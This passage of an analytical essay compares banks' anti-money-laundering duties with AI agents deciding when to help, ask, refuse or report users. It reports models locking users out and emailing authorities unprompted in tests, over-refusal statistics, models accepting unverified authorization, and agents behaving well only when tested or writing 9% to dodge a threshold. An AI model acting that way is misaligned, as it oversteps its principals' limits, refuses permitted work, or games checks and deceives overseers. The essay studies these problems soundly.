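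The researchers deliberately made these tasks confusing by building them from harmful ones, so agents should do much better on ordinary office work. The test does not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. Still, the results suggest that agents can become more useful without becoming less safe. Kimi K3 blocked as many forbidden tasks as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many permitted ones. Yang and colleagues built an add-on that uses what an agent has found so far to revise its reasoning before each action. Across ten systems, the add-on raised the completion rate for permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and the blocking rate for forbidden ones by 5.4 points.

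Coding agents did much better in Anthropic's own test, which used 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones on sensitive subjects such as testing a website for weaknesses. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 helped with more of the permitted requests (99.7%) but refused only 83.6% of the malicious ones. Anthropic had found the same trade-off between two versions of Sonnet. The newer version refused malicious coding requests much more reliably but also refused permitted ones more often. In these tests, it is usually clear from the request whether it is allowed, which makes them easier than tasks where the agent has to find out.

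### The developers' own rules

Banking law says how much suspicion obliges a bank to act. AI developers have published rules for their models too, but these work differently.

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to judge from a request whether the user meant harm, and then to answer fully or refuse. This works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers can be used for good or harm. One example OpenAI gave was a question about how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. Someone designing a fireworks display might need to know this, and so might someone building a bomb.

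In August 2025, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* described a new approach that the company had used for GPT-5, based on whether the answer is safe instead of what the user intends. Training penalizes unsafe content, especially if it is very dangerous, and otherwise rewards usefulness. The model can therefore answer part of the firework question, for instance by referring the user to the manufacturer's manual without giving any figures.

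Like a sanctions list, this approach is attractive because nobody has to guess what the user is thinking. But OpenAI still judges users, and it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk, much as banks check high-risk customers more closely.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which states how the model should behave and why. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to do serious harm, but it can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

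The constitution gives no formula, but the earlier threshold for reporting a customer, *C* / (*C* + *M*), fits its reasoning. Here *C* is the benefit an honest sender loses if Claude refuses, and *M* is the harm a malicious sender could do with the answer. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, Claude should refuse once more than one sender in 1,000 is malicious. If the harm is a quarter of the benefit, Claude should refuse only if more than 80% of senders are malicious.

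This exercise lets Claude refuse without accusing anyone, but when it does, honest people lose an answer because of what strangers might do with it, as Dahabshiil's customers nearly lost their money transfers. The details of a request can narrow the group of people who might have sent it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want the knife to kill their sister.

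The constitution also treats facilitating harm as generally less serious than doing it directly. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who taught a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Both may have done something wrong, but the first is more to blame.

Neither company sets a level of suspicion at which a model must stop and ask a question. This leaves a lot to the model's judgment, which can fail. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

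### Models that contact the authorities

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model reported people on its own. Testers gave it control of a computer, showed it serious wrongdoing by its users and told it to take initiative. It often locked users out of the system or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it emailed US regulators about an imaginary drug company that was falsifying clinical trial data. Earlier Claude models did this too, but less readily.

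Models from other companies also report wrongdoing on their own. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) found that six of ten models sometimes did so, inside or outside the organization. Four reported in a small percentage of scenarios, GLM 5.1 in more than 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%. These rates exclude harmless scenarios, so they don't show how often the models would report innocent people.

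Anthropic treats reports that a model makes on its own as a fault, and its 2026 system card lists "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing" among the concerning behaviors it tests for. The Opus 4 system card warned that an agent might act on incomplete or misleading information. For example, a folder of apparently falsified trial data could be a training exercise, or someone could have planted it to get a colleague into trouble.

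Most reports from AI agents would also be false, as most bank alerts are. If 100 of 10 million tasks involved serious fraud, and agents reported 90% of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, the police would receive 90 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. Banks send their reports to an agency that exists to receive them, under rules that protect the people involved, but AI agents have no such agency or rules.

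The argument for letting agents report on their own is that a good human professional would sometimes do so. If an accountant discovered that a drug company was hiding deaths in a trial, and its managers refused to listen, many people would expect the accountant to go to the regulator. If an agent only refuses to help, the company can give the work to someone else, and patients continue to take the drug. This matters more as agents replace the employees who might have reported the company.

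Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its constitution says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once Claude has exhausted other options. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm and society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude's judgment may improve as models do, but the arrangements depend mostly on governments. Claude can still raise its concerns with the people it works for or refuse to continue, and company employees can refer a dangerous user to the police.

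### Five payments of $9,600

Suppose a company's finance director has to approve every payment above $10,000. An office manager tells the company's bookkeeping agent to pay a $48,000 invoice in five payments of $9,600. This looks like the restaurant owner's deposits, but the limit is the company's own rule, so evading it is not in itself a crime. The manager may be stealing from the company through a fake supplier, the director may be on vacation, or the contract may call for five installments.

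If the agent judges only the manager's stated intent, it will probably refuse a manager who admits to avoiding the director and make the payment for one who gives no reason, which rewards people for saying less. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* reports that 18 models overwhelmingly refused to help users get around rules, even absurd or unjust ones. The models often suggested going through official channels instead, which would be good advice here.

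Judging the output works well if the manager only wants advice, since explaining how installments work does no harm. But an agent's output includes the payments themselves, and these look the same whether or not the director has agreed to them. The agent therefore has to check the contract and look for an approval. If it finds neither, it can still safely prepare the payments and ask the director to approve the full $48,000.

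In Anthropic's exercise, the agent would imagine 1,000 office managers sending this request. Suppose 700 have a contract with installments, 250 want to avoid a slow director and 50 are stealing. Suppose also that a refusal wastes $50 of each manager's time, and half of the thieves then make the payments by hand, while asking the director costs $20 each time and stops 45 of the 50 thieves.

| Response to all 1,000 requests | Cost of delays | Stolen | Total |
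|---|---|---|---|
| Make the payments | $0 | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Refuse and tell nobody | $50,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Ask the director | $20,000 | $240,000 | $260,000 |

If only one of the 1,000 managers were a thief, asking would still be cheapest, at an expected cost of $24,800. Refusing would cost $74,000, more than the $48,000 lost by making every payment. So the agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of how many managers are dishonest to decide to ask.

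Asking the director is also different from the reporting that Anthropic discourages, because the director is part of the company the agent works for. If the agent emailed the police about all 1,000 managers, it would report 950 people who had stolen nothing.

Researchers might disagree about whether a refusal was a mistake. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test for agents that use tools, counts a refusal as justified if an approval requirement warrants it. The grading instructions in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) favor helpfully completing the task in borderline cases. The same refusal could therefore be correct in one test and an over-refusal in the other, so over-refusal rates from different tests are hard to compare.

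The manager might also claim that the director has already approved the payments. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify, and slightly more willing to bypass approval steps. A bookkeeping agent with these weaknesses might pay a thief who lied to it. The company's payment software could guard against this by adding up all payments on the same invoice and holding them until the director approves the total, whatever the manager has told the agent.

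## Where the comparison between banks and AI agents holds and where it fails

A bookkeeping agent that sees a suspicious invoice and a bank that receives three cash deposits of $9,500 have much the same choice. Each can help, ask questions, report or refuse, and each can mistakenly help a criminal or turn away an honest person. The nine cases so far differ in what triggers a response, who decides and how each mistake affects the party that makes it.

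| Case | Trigger | Response | Who decides | Cost of missing a crime | Cost of wronging an honest person | Reasons given | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK reports (*Da Silva*) | A more than fanciful possibility of crime | Report | Bank staff | Up to 5 years in prison | Usually none | None | None |
| US reports | Suspicion or reason to suspect | Report, usually proceed | The bank | Fines | Usually none | The facts, if the bank chooses | None |
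| UK payment pause (*Shah*) | A more than fanciful possibility of crime | Hold the payment, ask for consent | National Crime Agency | Up to 14 years in prison | None if the suspicion was honest | Usually none | A court, very rarely |
| US sanctions (Apple, Ramirez) | A listed name or owner | Block the payment | The company, then OFAC | A penalty, even without knowledge | Damages in some cases | Varies | OFAC, with no deadline |
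| Due diligence (TD Bank) | A new account or higher risk | Ask questions | The bank | $3.1 billion for TD | Usually none | Optional | None |
| Closure by category (Barclays) | The risk of a whole sector | Close the account | The bank | Fines | None, unless the bank dominates its market | The sector's risk | A court, in this case |
| Individual closure (Coutts) | Losses and worry about reputation | Close the account | A bank committee | Not at issue | Resignations and a settlement | None at first | The ombudsman |
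| Reports by OpenAI | A credible and imminent risk of violence | Ban the user, tell the police | Company staff | Public criticism, no set fine | No set penalty | The company's choice | The company's choice |
| Answers from AI models | Likely harm weighed against benefit | Help, ask or refuse | The model, under its developer's rules | No set fine | Lost customers | Sometimes | Rephrase, or try another model |

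### Mistakes follow the penalties

Banks usually lose more by missing a crime than by wronging an honest customer, so they tend to err against honest customers. They report too much, flag innocent people and close whole categories of accounts. TD Bank is an exception, because it faced the same penalties as other banks and still let criminals in. Its executives had to meet a budget every year, while the fine came only in 2024, so until then stricter checks would have cost the bank more than lax ones. Coutts did suffer for its treatment of Farage, largely because he could make the bank's file on him front-page news.

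This pattern doesn't prove that penalties cause the mistakes. The closest thing to an experiment came when Britain exempted more small payments from the consent rule, and requests for consent fell. But the government changed the duty without changing the penalty, so the result shows only that banks respond to what the law requires.

AI models sometimes help criminals and sometimes refuse honest users, and no law sets a penalty for either mistake. Developers can set penalties during training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a method in which half of the model's reward on harmless prompts comes from a system that scores helpfulness. The other half comes from a system that discourages refusals by grading answers from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for one that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests. Bank regulators have rarely penalized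 banks so directly for turning away honest customers.

### When to refuse and when to ask

The earlier threshold for reporting a customer can be adapted to refusing one. If wrongly helping a criminal costs *H*, wrongly refusing an honest person costs *B* and the probability of crime is *p*, refusing is cheaper when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *H* is 9 and *B* is 1, an agent should refuse when the probability of crime is above 10%. At 4%, the expected harm from helping is 0.36 and the expected benefit lost by refusing is 0.96, so the agent should help.

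The company that runs the agent may have a different threshold, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose it would lose the full 9 by helping a criminal but only 0.1 by refusing an honest customer, who bears the other 0.9. Its threshold is 0.1/9.1, or about 1%, and it will refuse many people it ought to help. Suppose instead that a wrong refusal costs the company the full 1 in lost business, but the police so rarely trace a crime back to the agent that the expected penalty for helping a criminal is 0.1. The threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 91%, and the agent will help people who are probably criminals.

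The agent can also ask a question. Suppose asking carries a loss of 0.05 and always settles the matter. Asking is then better than helping when 9 × *p* is more than 0.05, which means *p* is above about 0.6%, and better than refusing when 1 − *p* is more than 0.05, which means *p* is below 95%. So the agent should ask in nearly every case where it has real doubt, and the 10% threshold hardly matters.

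But criminals can lie. If a share *L* of them give a convincing answer and the agent then helps them, asking costs 0.05 + *p* × *L* × 9. The range in which asking is the best choice shrinks quickly:

| Criminals who lie successfully | Probability of crime at which the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% to 95% |
| A quarter | 0.7% to 29% |
| Half | 1.1% to 17% |
| Nine in ten | 5.6% to 10.4% |
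| 95% or more | None |

The agent should help if the probability of crime is below the range for asking questions, and refuse if it is above. Successful lying mostly lowers the upper limit of that range. At a 30% probability of crime, the agent should ask if its questions always expose criminals, but refuse if a quarter of criminals can lie successfully. The range narrows further when some honest people can't prove their story. If half the criminals lie successfully and a fifth of honest people fail to convince the agent, it should ask only when the probability is between about 5% and 14%.

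A question is more useful when its answer is harder to fake. Asking a suspect whether the money is legitimate is nearly useless. Asking for the till receipts is better, and messaging the finance director is better still, because the suspect doesn't write the reply.

Current models seem to ask much less often than these figures would justify. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask the user to clarify them. Earlier research reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that ten models asked too few questions and that the problem worsened as conversations grew longer. Agents using software tools also tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. That habit would be dangerous in a bookkeeping agent, which might make up the director's approval.

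Users seem to want models to ask questions before refusing. Both users and professionals favored this in interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental-health conversations. When one user talked about how alcohol affects people as they age, the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. The interviewees also recognized that asking about intent raises privacy and safety problems.

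Telling a model to be more careful is a poor substitute for having it ask the user a question, which can bring in new information. According to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a developer's instructions change how readily a model refuses more than they improve its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Telling it to be more careful is therefore like lowering the cut-off for sanctions matches. One set of instructions in the study tells the model to ask a single question if missing context could change whether it should answer.

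### What a bank has and an agent lacks

A bank has checked its customer's identity and can compare this week's deposits with last year's, while an AI agent may have only one conversation with a stranger to go on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives this limited information as a reason for caution when Claude finds apparent fraud during a task. For example, Claude may not know that an investigation is already under way.

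How much this difference matters depends on the agent's job. A chatbot answering an anonymous question has far less information than a bank. The restaurant's bookkeeping agent may have more, because the bank sees only the deposits, while the agent also has access to the invoices, payroll and till records. Unverified claims still matter because, as Anthropic points out, a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the harm, although this does not protect the victim.

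An agent also has no official recipient for its reports, and its developer has much narrower legal protection for reporting than a bank does, mainly for emergencies and child abuse material. The developer could add some protection by contract. HSBC won against Shah because the judge found an unwritten term that let the bank hold a suspicious payment, and a company that runs agents could put a similar term in writing. But a contract can't provide a defense to a charge of money laundering.

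Banks also have the advantage of providing a narrow service. Regulators can list 18 red flags for payroll fraud because the payments tend to look alike. An agent might draft a lease, book a flight and change a company's software in one afternoon, and each task has its own warning signs. The harm from a mistake, which the formula takes into account, also varies by task, so a threshold that suited large bank transfers would be far too strict for party invitations.

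The hardest difference to deal with may be in the duty of loyalty. A bank is not usually a fiduciary, someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, but an AI agent may come closer to being one. In August 2025, more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI, the proposal that agents should refuse illegal orders. They overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots met the traditional conditions for imposing fiduciary duties, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

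An AI agent's duties to its user are compatible with asking questions and refusing requests. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles a user's financial transactions. Under the law of agency, it should stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask for clarification when necessary. A secret report to the police is much harder to reconcile with loyalty, because the agent would be using what the user told it in confidence against that user.

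Lawyers may be a better comparison than banks. Britain's duty to report money laundering exempts legal advisers who learn of it in privileged circumstances, unless the client wants the advice to further a crime. Whom an AI agent can tell also depends on whom it serves. If an office manager is stealing from a company, an agent loyal to the company has reason to tell the finance director, but if a restaurant's sole owner is laundering money, the agent has nobody inside the business to tell.

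Finally, banks fear fines, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the threat of punishment would deter AI agents, because their motivations may differ greatly from those of people and companies. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A penalty would have to fall on the developer or on the company using the agent, and influence the agent's behavior through its design.

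Insurance could make the link between penalties and mistakes weaker for AI agents than it is in banking. Developers already insure themselves against claims by third parties, so penalties improve their behavior only if insurers can price the risk or help to reduce it. Some workshop participants were skeptical, because insurance against hacking does not seem to have improved companies' security much.

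### What an agent can do better, and how its mistakes spread

In some respects an agent would make a better gatekeeper than a bank. It can read every invoice before paying it, whereas the executive in charge of compliance at TD Bank did not carefully read the reports that singled out David's network. It can ask for a receipt at any hour for a fraction of a cent. Making an agent apply one rule to every customer is also easier than getting thousands of tellers to make the same judgment.

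Consistency becomes a problem when the rule is wrong. Suppose a model handles 200 million payment requests a year, and a badly written rule makes it refuse one honest request in 1,000. It would wrongly refuse about 200,000 requests a year, all for the same reason. A customer whom one bank turns away can try another, but if many companies build their agents on the same model, the next agent will refuse too. A launderer who finds wording that gets past the rule can also use it on all of those agents. Anthropic makes a similar point when it describes Claude's decisions as more like policies than individual choices.

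A developer can correct a mistaken rule for every user with one update, which a bank cannot do with its branch staff. But the developer must first learn of the mistake, and honest users who are refused may go elsewhere without complaining.

Courts could create the same problem. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose interpretation of a law changes the behavior of every law-following agent at once. Even a conscientious judge's unusual legal views would then have enormous effects. The paper suggests that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

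### Perfect enforcement, discrimination and pretended obedience

Much of the workshop was about the dangers of agents that obey the law too strictly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues compare automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law. Jakob Merane, a participant who studies automated enforcement, gave the example of a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it had led to millions in fines. Automatic monitoring could also lead to rarely enforced rules being applied in ways the legislators never intended.

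Legislators generally write laws on the assumption that people will sometimes break them. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit would obey it even when taking a dying passenger to the hospital. An agent that refused to run the restaurant's payroll because of a small error on one payslip could hurt the staff more than the error did. The legal scholar Bart Custers argues that perfect enforcement would also stop legal systems from developing, because some disobedience helps to change bad laws.

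This objection is stronger for duties to report, which cover much innocent conduct, than for money laundering itself, which few people want the law to tolerate even in small amounts. An agent that applied the *Da Silva* test literally to every payment would probably report far more people than British bank staff do.

Agents might also discriminate without being told to. Suppose an agent learns during training that men commit more violent crimes than women. It might then refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman. That could be unlawful in legal systems that prohibit indirect discrimination, meaning practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. Withholding a person's sex or nationality from the agent might not help, because the agent could infer them from a name or from the country where the money is going.

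The threshold formula makes this worse if an agent applies it to groups. Suppose 12% of the requests from one group are criminal and 2% of those from another. With *H* at 9 and *B* at 1, an agent that can only help or refuse will refuse everyone in the first group, though 88% of them are honest, and help everyone in the second. This is still de-risking, though calculated more precisely. If the agent can also ask a question before deciding, asking is best for both groups, even if half the criminals lie successfully, so everyone gets the same question. The agent could still judge the two groups' answers differently. Developers can test for this, as Wang and colleagues did, by sending the same request with only the user's identity changed.

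Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises the opposite worry, that agents will only appear to obey. She accepts that legislators could give agents legal duties without making them legal persons, since similar arrangements already exist in Spanish law and British investment trusts. But she has technical doubts. Capable models can sometimes recognize a test and behave well until it is over, which she calls "performative compliance". She also says *Law-Following AI* gives no technical reason to think that developers can align a model with the law more easily than with human values.

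Her other objection is that an agent that follows the letter of a rule may find the easiest way around it, while one that follows its spirit has to judge the rule's purpose, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. Under the $10,000 cash reporting rule, for example, an agent ordered never to split a deposit "to evade a report" might split it to satisfy the insurer instead, and give that reason in its log.

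A numerical threshold can be abused in the same way. If a developer trains an agent to stop whenever it writes down a probability above 10%, the agent may learn to write 9%. Hernandez Delgado recommends testing for agents whose obedience changes with the setting, along with monitoring and limits on what agents can do after release. The banking equivalent is checking the payments that the system let through, which TD Bank had largely stopped doing.

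### Three places to put the threshold

The best argument for requiring agents to act on suspicion is that they often have the evidence in front of them. A legal duty to do so could also give their developers the incentive that Kraakman thought a gatekeeper needs. If an agent replaces a worker who might have noticed a suspicious pattern, and nobody requires the agent to ask about it, the pattern may go unquestioned.

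Some evidence suggests that models could apply an objective test of suspicion. In research discussed at the workshop, models' judgments about negligence closely resembled those of human jurors. Like the jurors, the models gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. That weighting would be awkward here, because there is not yet a common practice for agents that suspect their users.

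Under another proposal from the workshop, an AI's conduct would be unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Applying this test to laundering would require reliable figures on which payments were criminal, and governments have mostly failed to collect such figures about bank reports. The test would also count the launderers an agent helped but probably not the honest people it refused, so developers would have the same reason as banks to turn people away. These problems are much less serious if an agent that suspects laundering only has to ask questions.

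A duty based on knowledge would require an agent to refuse only if it knew, or was almost certain, that it was helping with a crime. People could then tell it awkward facts without having to prove their innocence, much as they can with a lawyer. The main American laundering offenses also require knowledge that the money came from crime. Anthropic uses a similar standard for Claude's few absolute prohibitions, which apply when Claude knows, or thinks it "quite likely", that it would be doing something forbidden. In less certain cases, Claude weighs costs and benefits.

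Under the formula, a threshold of 90% is right only if wrongly refusing someone is nine times as bad as wrongly helping. That may be true of information anyone can find in a library, because a refusal stops almost no crime and annoys many honest people. It is rarely true of a large, irreversible payment. A knowledge test also rewards developers for building agents that don't look for signs of crime, which is the problem that the willful blindness doctrine and due diligence rules are meant to solve.

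Courts would also have to decide what an agent knows. The workshop participants split evenly on whether a human's mental state is something real inside the person or the best explanation of how that person behaves. For AI systems, most preferred some version of the second view. On that view, if an agent varied its deposits to keep each one under $10,000, a court could treat it as knowing about the limit without deciding whether it has a mind.

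An agent could refuse obvious crimes, otherwise do its work, and leave the search for suspicious patterns to the company that runs it or to the state, which have more information. The company can see patterns that don't show up in a single conversation. If a user makes five payments of $9,600 in five separate sessions, each looks ordinary to the agent handling it, but the company can add them up. Anthropic likewise tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard and need not act as the last line of defense.

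The state can also act after a crime, through the police and the courts, which is partly why O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan do not insist on law-following agents for private users. Some workshop participants thought that adapting the existing rules on employers' liability for their staff would give companies enough reason to control their agents. This approach leaves decisions about what is suspicious to people whom a court can question and punish.

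The police can't investigate what nobody notices, and by the time they learn of a payment, the money may have passed through several countries. A company that looks for patterns may have more information than its agent, but it must monitor its users' private work to get it. It still has to decide how much suspicion is enough to justify a report. OpenAI's employees read the Tumbler Ridge conversations without deciding to call the police.
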